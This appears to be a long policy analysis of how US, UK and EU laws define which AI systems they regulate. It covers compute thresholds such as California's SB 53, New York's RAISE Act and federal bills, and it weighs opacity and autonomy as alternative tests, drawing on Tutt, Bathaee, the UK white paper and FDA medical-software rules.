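- Its designers meant it to think or act like a human.
- It is a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
- Its designers meant it to act rationally.

The list describes AI in terms of autonomy, human likeness, technique and rational action. A system has to fit only one description, so the broadest one sets the scope. The Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024), an essay from a US science-policy group, singles out the fourth description, which covers techniques that approximate a cognitive task, because almost any software does that.

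The first description comes closest to defining AI by autonomy, but it is very broad. A heating thermostat, for example, copes with unpredictable weather and nobody oversees it. The description does not require opacity, because "unpredictable" refers to the circumstances in which the system works. A system can meet the description even if its developers can predict exactly what it will do in each circumstance.

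In 2024, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply section 238(g) in a way that largely stopped autonomy from affecting which systems count as AI. Under its memorandum, a system can qualify whether it is fully autonomous, partly autonomous or not autonomous, and no system is too simple to qualify. The memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which is similar to the EU's exclusion in recital 12.

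The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 has a different definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It follows the OECD's 2019 text, with "human-defined objectives" and outputs limited to predictions, recommendations or decisions. Congress added a second sentence, which describes such systems as perceiving environments through inputs, turning those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options. It left out the OECD's sentence about autonomy.

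According to the Good Science Project, the autocorrect function in Microsoft Word would have met this definition nearly 20 years ago because it makes recommendations. It would have met the first sentence of the definition, but the second is harder to satisfy because it requires a model built by automated analysis. A program that compares each word with a list typed in by programmers has not built such a model. A court that fully applied the second sentence could exclude a lot of simple software.

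The list of outputs, by contrast, may be too narrow. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, notes that the OECD's 2019 wording arguably leaves out systems that generate content. The US statute, which Congress wrote before chatbots became popular, lists the same three outputs. A language model probably still qualifies, but only because it works internally by predicting the next piece of text.

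The same act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to prepare a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published this voluntary framework in 2023. The framework's definition of AI drops "human-defined" from the act's wording, treats the three outputs as examples, and restores the sentence about "varying levels of autonomy". NIST also keeps a glossary with five more definitions of AI, which the Good Science Project considers even broader than the act's.

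| Text | What makes a system AI | Place of autonomy | Place of human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) | Any one of five descriptions | Half of one description | None |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Perceiving, modelling and formulating options for human-defined objectives | None | None |
| NIST's 2023 framework | Generating outputs for a given set of objectives | Varies, with no minimum | None |

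These definitions rarely impose obligations on private companies by themselves. They mainly determine which projects a federal agency has to list, fund or supervise, so reading them too broadly creates some extra paperwork for the agency. The wording matters more once a legislature attaches duties and penalties to it.

### New York City and the spreadsheet

Before New York City had regulated any AI systems, it learned how difficult it is to define which ones to cover. In 2017 the City Council created a task force to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems". The council's definition covered computerised algorithms that make decisions or help people make them, whatever technique they use.

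At one hearing, a city agency objected that this definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. The objection was sound, because a spreadsheet that adds up points to rank families waiting for housing is a computerised algorithm that helps an official decide. The task force could not agree on which systems the definition should cover. By the end of its eighteen months, O'Shaughnessy recounts, it had narrowed its aim from examining how the city used such systems to identifying which ones should be subject to oversight.

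A definition could easily have excluded spreadsheets, but it would also have excluded some harmful systems. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, UK regulators used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, so a definition limited to complex machine learning would not have covered it. Students and parents complained that it was unfair and hard to scrutinise, and senior civil servants resigned.

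O'Shaughnessy therefore recommends a broad scope by default, which lawmakers should narrow only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms specific to complex systems. Legislators would use general language, and specialised agencies would write the precise definitions. New York's task force is not an encouraging precedent for leaving definitions to specialists, but it could only make recommendations. An agency with the power to issue rules could at least settle on a definition.

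The city council took a simpler approach in 2021, when it regulated software for hiring and promotion. The law exempts tools such as calculators and spreadsheets, provided that they do not materially affect people.

### Colorado's test of consequential decisions

As enacted in 2024, Colorado's AI Act used the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, including inference from input, but omitted the reference to autonomy. Most of the Act's duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care.

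The act excluded spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spell-checkers from the high-risk category unless they made or substantially influenced a consequential decision. The housing spreadsheet would therefore have lost its exemption, but it would still have had to meet the definition of an AI system, and a formula written by an official may not.

The act still covered a system when a human made the final decision. If a lender's program recommended refusing a loan and an employee usually agreed, the program was still a substantial factor. The "substantial factor" test concerned how much a system contributed to a decision, which overlaps with autonomy, but it included systems that only advised. The act also required companies to give reasons for adverse decisions, whether they used a scorecard that anyone could read or a neural network that no one could explain.

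Because of industry opposition, legislators in 2025 delayed the act's start from February to the end of June 2026.

### The turn to frontier models

None of these definitions separates a small program from a model that might help someone build a weapon. In 2023, lawmakers began to identify frontier models, which are roughly the most advanced general-purpose models of their time, by how much computation developers used to train them.

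President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before then, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

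A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. It imposes lighter duties, mostly publishing information and reporting incidents. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, while the most demanding obligations apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

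New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to have enacted a law on frontier AI.

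| Text | Training operations | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
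| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Over 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million | Signed with amendments, including a $500 million revenue line |

The EU's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure.

An earlier version of SB 53 was broader. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology now sends the legislature a yearly report on whether to update the definitions, and only the legislature can change them.

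### How to count training operations

An operation here is a single multiplication or addition. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the two stages of each training step. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

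Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This agrees with the figure Meta published. The model is well above the EU's threshold and at 38% of California's. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size.

A regulator can check the estimate against the hardware. Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each one sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run would take about 69 days. If a developer claimed to have done it in a week on the same chips, the regulator would know the claim contained a mistake.

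The computation used in later stages of training is harder to count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on the attempts' scores. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training on it, and a developer may discard most attempts. The statute does not specify whether discarded attempts count. For a developer at 9 × 10^25 operations, this could determine whether the law applies.

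### The case for compute

Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must consider three things when assessing a definition: whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A threshold based on training compute does well on the first two. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead and reserve the chips, so it knows the approximate total before the model exists. A capability test can't give this advance notice because it requires a model to test.

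Under the statutory definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so its legal duties can begin before the model is finished.

Large training runs are also difficult to hide. At the speed assumed above, reaching 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 chips, plus a building and electricity to run them. Chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities would have records. By contrast, a company can remove an approval step from an AI agent in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing.

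Training a model at this scale costs too much for a university department or a twenty-person start-up to do it by accident, so neither needs a lawyer to establish that SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the "clear and narrow scope" that the two thresholds give the law, though it says the definition of a frontier model still needs work. By Schuett's criteria, a compute threshold is more precise and practicable than any definition of intelligence so far.

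The Good Science Project objects that regulating AI by the number of arithmetic operations used in training is like regulating wire fraud by an office building's electricity consumption. The comparison is unfair because electricity consumption has no connection with fraud, whereas models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A legislator can use compute as a proxy for capability without believing that every model above a compute threshold is dangerous. SB 53 requires developers of models above its threshold mainly to assess and disclose the models' risks.

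The essay's other objections are stronger. Nobody derived the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 from evidence about harm; they were just large numbers at the time. A dangerous system might also need little computation, if developers find much more efficient algorithms or give a small program more autonomy. The essay's example is a successor to Stuxnet (the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges) that could select its own government targets.

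### Powerful models below the line

In December 2026 there was direct evidence that efficient algorithms had made it possible to train frontier models with less compute than the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

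The total appears to include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that it does. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the models would not exceed the threshold under the statute's own method.

They are therefore not "frontier models" under California law, which does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases them. The company is probably still a frontier developer, since "most" leaves room for larger models, and a commenter on the same post guesses that its biggest ones did exceed 10^26. But coverage now depends perversely on efficiency. If two developers build equally capable models, one with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other with 2 × 10^26, the law covers only the second.

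An earlier sign of the problem came in early 2025, when Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Legislators in California and New York could reasonably have expected the threshold to cover the next generation, but it mostly did not.

Outsiders also have trouble verifying compute. Even after Kaplan's disclosure, the LessWrong commenter had to guess which Claude models had exceeded 10^26. Observers can see data centres, but they cannot see how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. An inspector with access to the company's records could find out, so verification depends on a power to inspect.

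Pretraining loss, Kaplan's main subject, is another possible proxy with similar faults. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluations used different settings, so the smaller gaps may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to explain that way.

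A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models, because large training runs become more common as chips improve. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the number of regulated models steady, but developers could no longer be sure in advance whether their models would be covered, because a competitor's larger run could raise the threshold.

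Compute thresholds still work as a first filter. A company that trains a model with 10^27 operations is very likely doing something a regulator should know about. There is much weaker evidence that a regulator can ignore a model below the threshold.

### Lower thresholds and other routes

One response is to lower the compute threshold, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending condition could cover a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing, which is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties.

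David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in late November that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the cutoff. By Kaplan's figures, published four days later, that estimate is a poor fit for most Claude models. Sacks's objection has merit against a compute threshold alone, but Anthropic's financial conditions would exempt the smaller developers he has in mind.

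In the first version of the RAISE Act, New York's legislature included models produced by distillation, where developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the larger model was itself covered and the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This rule covered some models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but not models that were efficient because their developers had found a better algorithm.

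Other state laws address different problems and apply regardless of training compute. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It also requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a tool that detects content those systems produce, and it has safety rules for companion chatbots. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can fall under any of these laws, but none requires its developer to assess whether it could help with a cyberattack.

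The California Department of Technology's first recommendations on the threshold are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because its instructions favour definitions that are simple and knowable in advance, the department may propose a different number but keep the same kind of test.

### The federal bills of late 2026

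Congress has not yet settled on a scope of its own. Eleven AI bills left House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. By December three bills on frontier AI were attracting most of the attention, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

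- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal standards.

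All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, so the state thresholds would still matter if one of the three passed.

Sponsors of federal AI bills describe coverage by the developer's size and whether its models are at the frontier. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 varied its requirements with the size of the developer, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to "frontier artificial intelligence" without defining it. According to the announcement, the law will adapt as technology changes, but its ability to do so will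 depend heavily on who is allowed to revise that term.

Under both the SAFE AI Act and SB 53, a system's autonomy matters only if the system qualifies as a frontier model. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" while they develop frontier models. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. SB 53 defines AI models as systems that vary in autonomy, without setting a required level, but the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

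Human understanding has even less of a role, and does not decide coverage in section 238(g), the National AI Initiative Act, NIST's framework, Colorado's 2024 act or SB 53. The closest American proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss, rather than understanding, would still determine which models the limits affected.

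## What is the case for defining regulated AI by opacity and autonomy?

Most of the laws described so far either ignore autonomy or accept very little of it, and hardly any use human understanding to decide coverage. Under the alternative, a law would cover a system that meets one or both of these conditions:

- Opacity: stated people, such as the developer or an inspector, cannot explain or predict the system's behaviour well enough for a stated purpose, even with access to it.
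- Autonomy: the system acts without a human deciding or approving each step.

Neither condition mentions intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives a theoretical reason for leaving it out. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that engineers have learned to build systems that pursue goals successfully without being intelligent. On this view, a system's actions are what matter to the people affected, and a court can examine those actions without asking whether the system does anything like thinking. But very simple machines also have agency in this broad sense, so a legislator would still have to decide how much agency a system needs before the law covers it.

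### Whether a system must meet one condition or both

The choice between "and" and "or" has a large effect on what the law covers, as four examples show:

| System | Opaque to its developer? | Acts without approval? | Covered under "or"? | Covered under "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network that freezes bank accounts it rates as suspicious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A neural network that marks possible tumours on a scan for a radiologist to assess | Yes | No | Yes | No |
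| A warehouse robot that plans its routes with a textbook algorithm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A points scorecard whose result a loan officer can overrule | No | No | No | No |

A law that covers any system that is opaque or autonomous could cover too much. A phone app that sorts holiday photos may use a neural network that nobody can fully explain, and a thermostat acts all day without approval. If the law required both properties, it could cover too little, since the tumour system would be exempt even if the radiologist nearly always agreed with it. A firm could also avoid regulation by fixing whichever problem was easier to fix, usually by adding an approval step, because explaining a neural network is much harder.

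The choice between "or" and "and" also affects how strict each condition should be. Under "or", a system that meets either condition is regulated, so legislators would have to set both thresholds high to keep out the photo app and the thermostat. Under "and", they could set both lower. They could also use both versions, for example by requiring firms to register systems that meet one condition and to get approval before releasing systems that meet both.

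### Foresight and correction

People can stop a computer error from doing harm in two ways. They can foresee it and then fix the system or keep it out of situations where it fails, or they can notice the error as it happens and step in. Opacity makes errors harder to foresee, and autonomy means that nobody checks the output before it takes effect. If a system is both opaque and autonomous, people may be unable to prevent the harm in either way.

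In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera give the example of a security service that uses machine learning to identify threats. The system wrongly flags an unarmed person, a mistake its users could not have predicted. But it can only flag people, so an officer reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon and stops the mistake from going further.

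Wood and Rebera then imagine the same software in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The same mistake could kill someone. The users may not be able to reduce the risk by limiting where they deploy the weapon, since they don't know which mistakes it could make. If the weapon is out of communication range, nobody can call off the attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how opacity and autonomy combine. Suppose a system would make 1,000 harmful errors if nobody intervened. Developers who understand the system foresee and prevent 80% of the errors, and a person who approves each step catches 90% of the rest. The table shows how many errors still cause harm.

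| | A person approves each step | Nobody approves the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Developers understand the system | 20 | 200 |
| The system is opaque | 100 | 1,000 |

Opacity alone multiplies the harmful errors by 5, autonomy alone by 10, and the two together by 50. This favours a law that covers only systems with both properties, or at least one that reserves its strictest duties for them.

However, the calculation assumes that a reviewer catches an opaque system's errors as reliably as a transparent system's. The security officer can do this, because the video shows whether the person is armed, regardless of how the software reached its conclusion. A loan officer who sees only a score of 412 has nothing to check it against. Wood and Rebera warn that people who supervise a system may understand it poorly, be unable to monitor every step, or trust it too readily. In high-frequency trading, no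 human is fast enough to intervene. If a reviewer catches only half of an opaque system's errors, the 100 in the table becomes 500.

A law that covers only systems that are both opaque and autonomous would therefore need to define approval. It could require the reviewer to have evidence other than the system's own output and enough time to consider it. Without such a rule, the law would exempt opaque systems whose human supervisors can't really correct them.

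The argument also covers only errors, but some systems do harm when they work as intended. For example, a lender could design a scorecard to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods and have a manager approve every refusal. If the scorecard were simple enough for everyone involved to understand, the system would be neither opaque nor autonomous, and discrimination law would have to deal with it.

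Wood and Rebera conclude that the people who use opaque systems need good judgement and suitable training. They do not propose a legal definition, and their example supports one only if we also assume that firms will not take enough care unless the law makes them.

### The UK white paper

The closest official version of the proposal is the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out planned policy. It defines AI by adaptivity and autonomy, two characteristics that "generate the need for a bespoke regulatory response". Adaptivity can make it difficult to explain the logic of a system's outcomes, and autonomy can make it difficult to assign responsibility for them. According to the paper, the combination can make a system's outputs hard to explain, predict or control.

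The white paper defines adaptivity more broadly than the OECD defines adaptiveness. A system qualifies if its developers trained it "once or continually", so a language model that stopped learning before its release still counts as adaptive.

Adaptivity can cause opacity, but the two are different. A definition based on adaptivity would cover a semi-automatic credit scorecard that a clerk can read, but miss a tax authority's thirty-year-old program that no employee can fully follow. A definition based on opacity to the people who run the system would cover the tax program and exclude the scorecard.

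The paper's examples also set a low standard for autonomy. An image generator counts as autonomous because its user does not oversee how it makes the picture. Another example is a medical triage system that recommends treatment "either to a medical professional or straight to a patient". The paper treats the two recipients as a single case, although a doctor can question the advice before anyone acts on it and a patient may not know enough to question it.

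The UK government could accept this imprecision because the definition was not meant to bind anyone directly. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and explainability, and would define AI for their own sectors. The government argued that it did not need "rigid legal definitions" because it was not creating blanket rules for particular technologies. The paper therefore gives good reasons for caring about these properties but did not have to show that a court could use them to decide which firms must comply.

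The Sunak government planned to start without legislation and expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles. It lost office in July 2024. That month, the new Labour government announced plans for binding requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, which shifted the focus to capability.

### Tutt's scale of algorithms

Legal scholars in the United States had discussed both properties before the UK government did. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, listed autonomy, problems of control and opaque research and development among AI's problematic characteristics. A year later, Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them. The agency could classify algorithms as follows:

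| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | It follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | It is not fully determined, but people can easily predict and explain how it varies |
| 2 | Black box | People find it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | It can pass a Turing test |
| 4 | Singularity | It can repeatedly improve itself |

Only the "most opaque, complex, and dangerous types" would face regulatory scrutiny, and the vast majority of algorithms would not. Types 0 to 2 form a scale of opacity, but types 3 and 4 depend on intelligence and self-improvement. A simple chatbot that passed for a person would therefore be type 3, oddly ranked above an opaque type 2 system that controls a power grid. The classification also omits autonomy, so an algorithm keeps the same type whether it advises a surgeon or operates alone.

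Tutt's comparison with medicines is more useful than the scale. Researchers often cannot explain why a drug works or predict its side effects, because the body's chemistry is complex. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. The FDA deals with this uncertainty by requiring controlled trials. Similarly, Tutt suggests that the maker of a self-driving car might have to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

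A law can therefore cover a system because it is opaque without requiring the developer to make it transparent. A strict duty to explain would ban any system that nobody can explain, including some that work very well. The law would need to define "understood" carefully, though. A successful trial lets people predict how often a system will fail, but not which journey will end in a crash. If predicting the failure rate counted as understanding, the law would stop covering a system as soon as it passed the trial, and nobody would have to monitor it afterwards.

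The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that FDA-style regulation could turn into "check-box certification" and create opportunities for companies to capture the regulator. These risks come from requiring approval before sale rather than from defining regulated AI by opacity and autonomy. A law could use the same definition and require only incident reports.

### Bathaee's four combinations

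Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, uses both opacity and autonomy, but to decide lawsuits. American courts often ask what a person intended or could have foreseen, and they rely on testimony, emails and memos to find out. An opaque AI system cannot give its reasons, and its user may not have known what it would do. Bathaee therefore varies the legal test with the system's transparency and the amount of human supervision:

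| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation | Courts ask whether the user was justified in relying on a system they did not understand |
| Less supervision | Courts ask whether the developer or user took reasonable care | The developer or user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

Suppose a bank uses an opaque system to value the homes behind its mortgages, and investors lose money because the valuations are wrong. If bank staff supervise the system, a court would look at their behaviour. The staff may be liable if they ignored an unreasonable result or failed to set up adequate testing.

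For systems that act alone, Bathaee borrows from the law on employers, who can be liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising someone. If the system is also opaque, the court would ask whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. An injured person would have to show only that harm was a foreseeable result of letting such a system act unsupervised, not that the firm could foresee the particular harm. Otherwise a firm could defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own product.

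This scheme has a separate rule for each combination of opacity and autonomy, so it doesn't have to choose between "and" and "or". But a court applies it after an accident, when the court can examine one system and its owner's conduct. A definition of which AI is regulated has to work before any accident, and for firms that may never go to court. Bathaee also opposes detailed transparency rules, which could be too expensive for start-ups and could effectively ban some useful systems. The article therefore supports treating opacity and autonomy as legally important, but not necessarily using them to decide who needs a regulator's permission.

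### The EU's withdrawn liability directive

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) addressed a similar problem. Under most national laws in the EU, an injured person has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. According to the Commission, AI's "complexity, autonomy and opacity" could make this too difficult or expensive.

Suppose a company sends a delivery robot outside its permitted area, and the robot hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can show that the company broke the rules and that the robot caused the injury, but may be unable to show how the violation led the software to cause it. The directive would have let the court presume this link if the company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's output, and the pedestrian proved that the output caused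 the injury. The company could then have tried to rebut the presumption.

Autonomy helped determine which claims the directive covered. If a system only gave advice and a person assessed it before acting, the directive did not apply, because the victim could trace the damage to a human decision. The weakness of this exclusion is that a person may follow an opaque system's advice without being able to check it.

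Opacity helped determine when the presumption applied. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if the court found that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving the link, and the court could consider the system's autonomy and opacity in deciding this. For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise.

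In the directive, opacity therefore meant opacity to the victim. This makes sense for compensation, but a law meant to prevent accidents should depend on whether the developer or operator understands the system, because they are the ones who can change it or switch it off. A single definition for both purposes would have to name both groups.

The directive also applied these tests only to systems that met the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so someone injured by opaque software outside that definition could not rely on the presumption. A companion proposal on defective products relied less on defining AI. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, it would have eased the burden of proof where "technical or scientific complexity" made a defect or its effects hard to prove. That condition resembles opacity and does not require autonomy.

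The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It approved the withdrawal on 16 July, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (October 2025). The IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) adds that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Its failure seems to have been mainly political. No court ever applied the tests, so there is no record of how well they would have worked.

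Some scholars object to the description of AI that these documents share. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead people who assess liability law. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that the causal links between human conduct and harm are widely distributed. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that the people who choose opacity are often those who benefit from it.

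These are good reasons to define the terms carefully. Autonomy here means that a firm has decided to let software act without approval, not that the software has a will of its own. Opacity is often partly a decision too, since a firm may be able to choose a simpler model. If such choices bring a system within the law, firms have a reason to make them more carefully. But the definition would not solve Kim's problem of dividing responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm.

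### Harmless black boxes and the question of stakes

Many systems are both opaque and autonomous but do no serious harm. A program that recommends films may choose a bad one for reasons nobody can explain, but at worst the user wastes an evening. The UK white paper concedes that in many settings an AI system's unexplained logic "poses no substantial risk". It adds that some decisions by AI may be no harder to explain than similar decisions by people.

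Two failures that Tutt describes show why opacity and autonomy are not enough to measure danger. In 2011, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its engineers could suggest several explanations but did not know which was right and had no ready way to prevent a repeat. In 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot system failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. Investigators again had several possible explanations, such as the sensors missing the lorry or the software mistaking it for an overhead sign. The cause was similarly uncertain in both cases, but Watson's mistake harmed no one.

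The natural reply is to add stakes as a third condition, so that the law covers an opaque or autonomous system only if its errors could cause serious harm. Most of the earlier proposals already do something like this. Tutt would regulate only dangerous algorithms. Bathaee would make firms liable even without negligence when an autonomous system does a critical job, such as a medical procedure, but would require negligence in less dangerous settings. The UK government was most concerned about significant decisions, such as those affecting someone's health.

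Serious harm is hard to define without going back to a list of uses. A list would leave the same gap as the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which do not cover the purchasing assistant described earlier. Listing whole sectors would be too broad. As the white paper points out, a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be low-risk even in critical infrastructure.

A law could instead define stakes by the loss an error could cause. It might cover systems that can injure someone, cut off an essential service or spend more than a fixed sum. This would include the purchasing assistant and exclude the film recommender, whatever their industry. Firms would have to estimate the worst their systems could do, which is harder than checking a list but doesn't require explaining how the systems work.

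A stakes condition would also make "or" more practical, because legislators would no longer need "and" to keep harmless systems out. The law would cover any opaque or autonomous system whose errors could cause serious harm. That would include the tumour-marking system, even though a radiologist assesses its output. It would include the warehouse robot only if the robot was heavy or fast enough to hurt someone.

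## Which existing rules already depend on whether a system is understood or acts alone?

Some laws and rules already use opacity or autonomy to decide which systems they cover, or how much scrutiny those systems need. Each applies to a field where mistakes can clearly do serious harm, such as medicine, credit or weapons, so the drafters had less need for a separate test of how much harm a system could do. Five examples show how firms, officials and courts apply the two properties.

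### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress made an exception for some programs that advise clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The exception contains the nearest thing to an opacity test now in force. A program qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

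- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as laboratory instruments and heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, not a patient.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the program.

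The requirement of independent review makes opacity a trigger for regulation. Congress specified that a health care professional must be able to understand the program in order to decide whether to follow its advice about a particular patient. Autonomy matters too, because the FDA does not accept that a program merely supports a professional if its developer means it to replace or direct their judgement. Since a program must meet every criterion to escape regulation, an advisory program is a device if it either is opaque to its user or takes over the user's decision.

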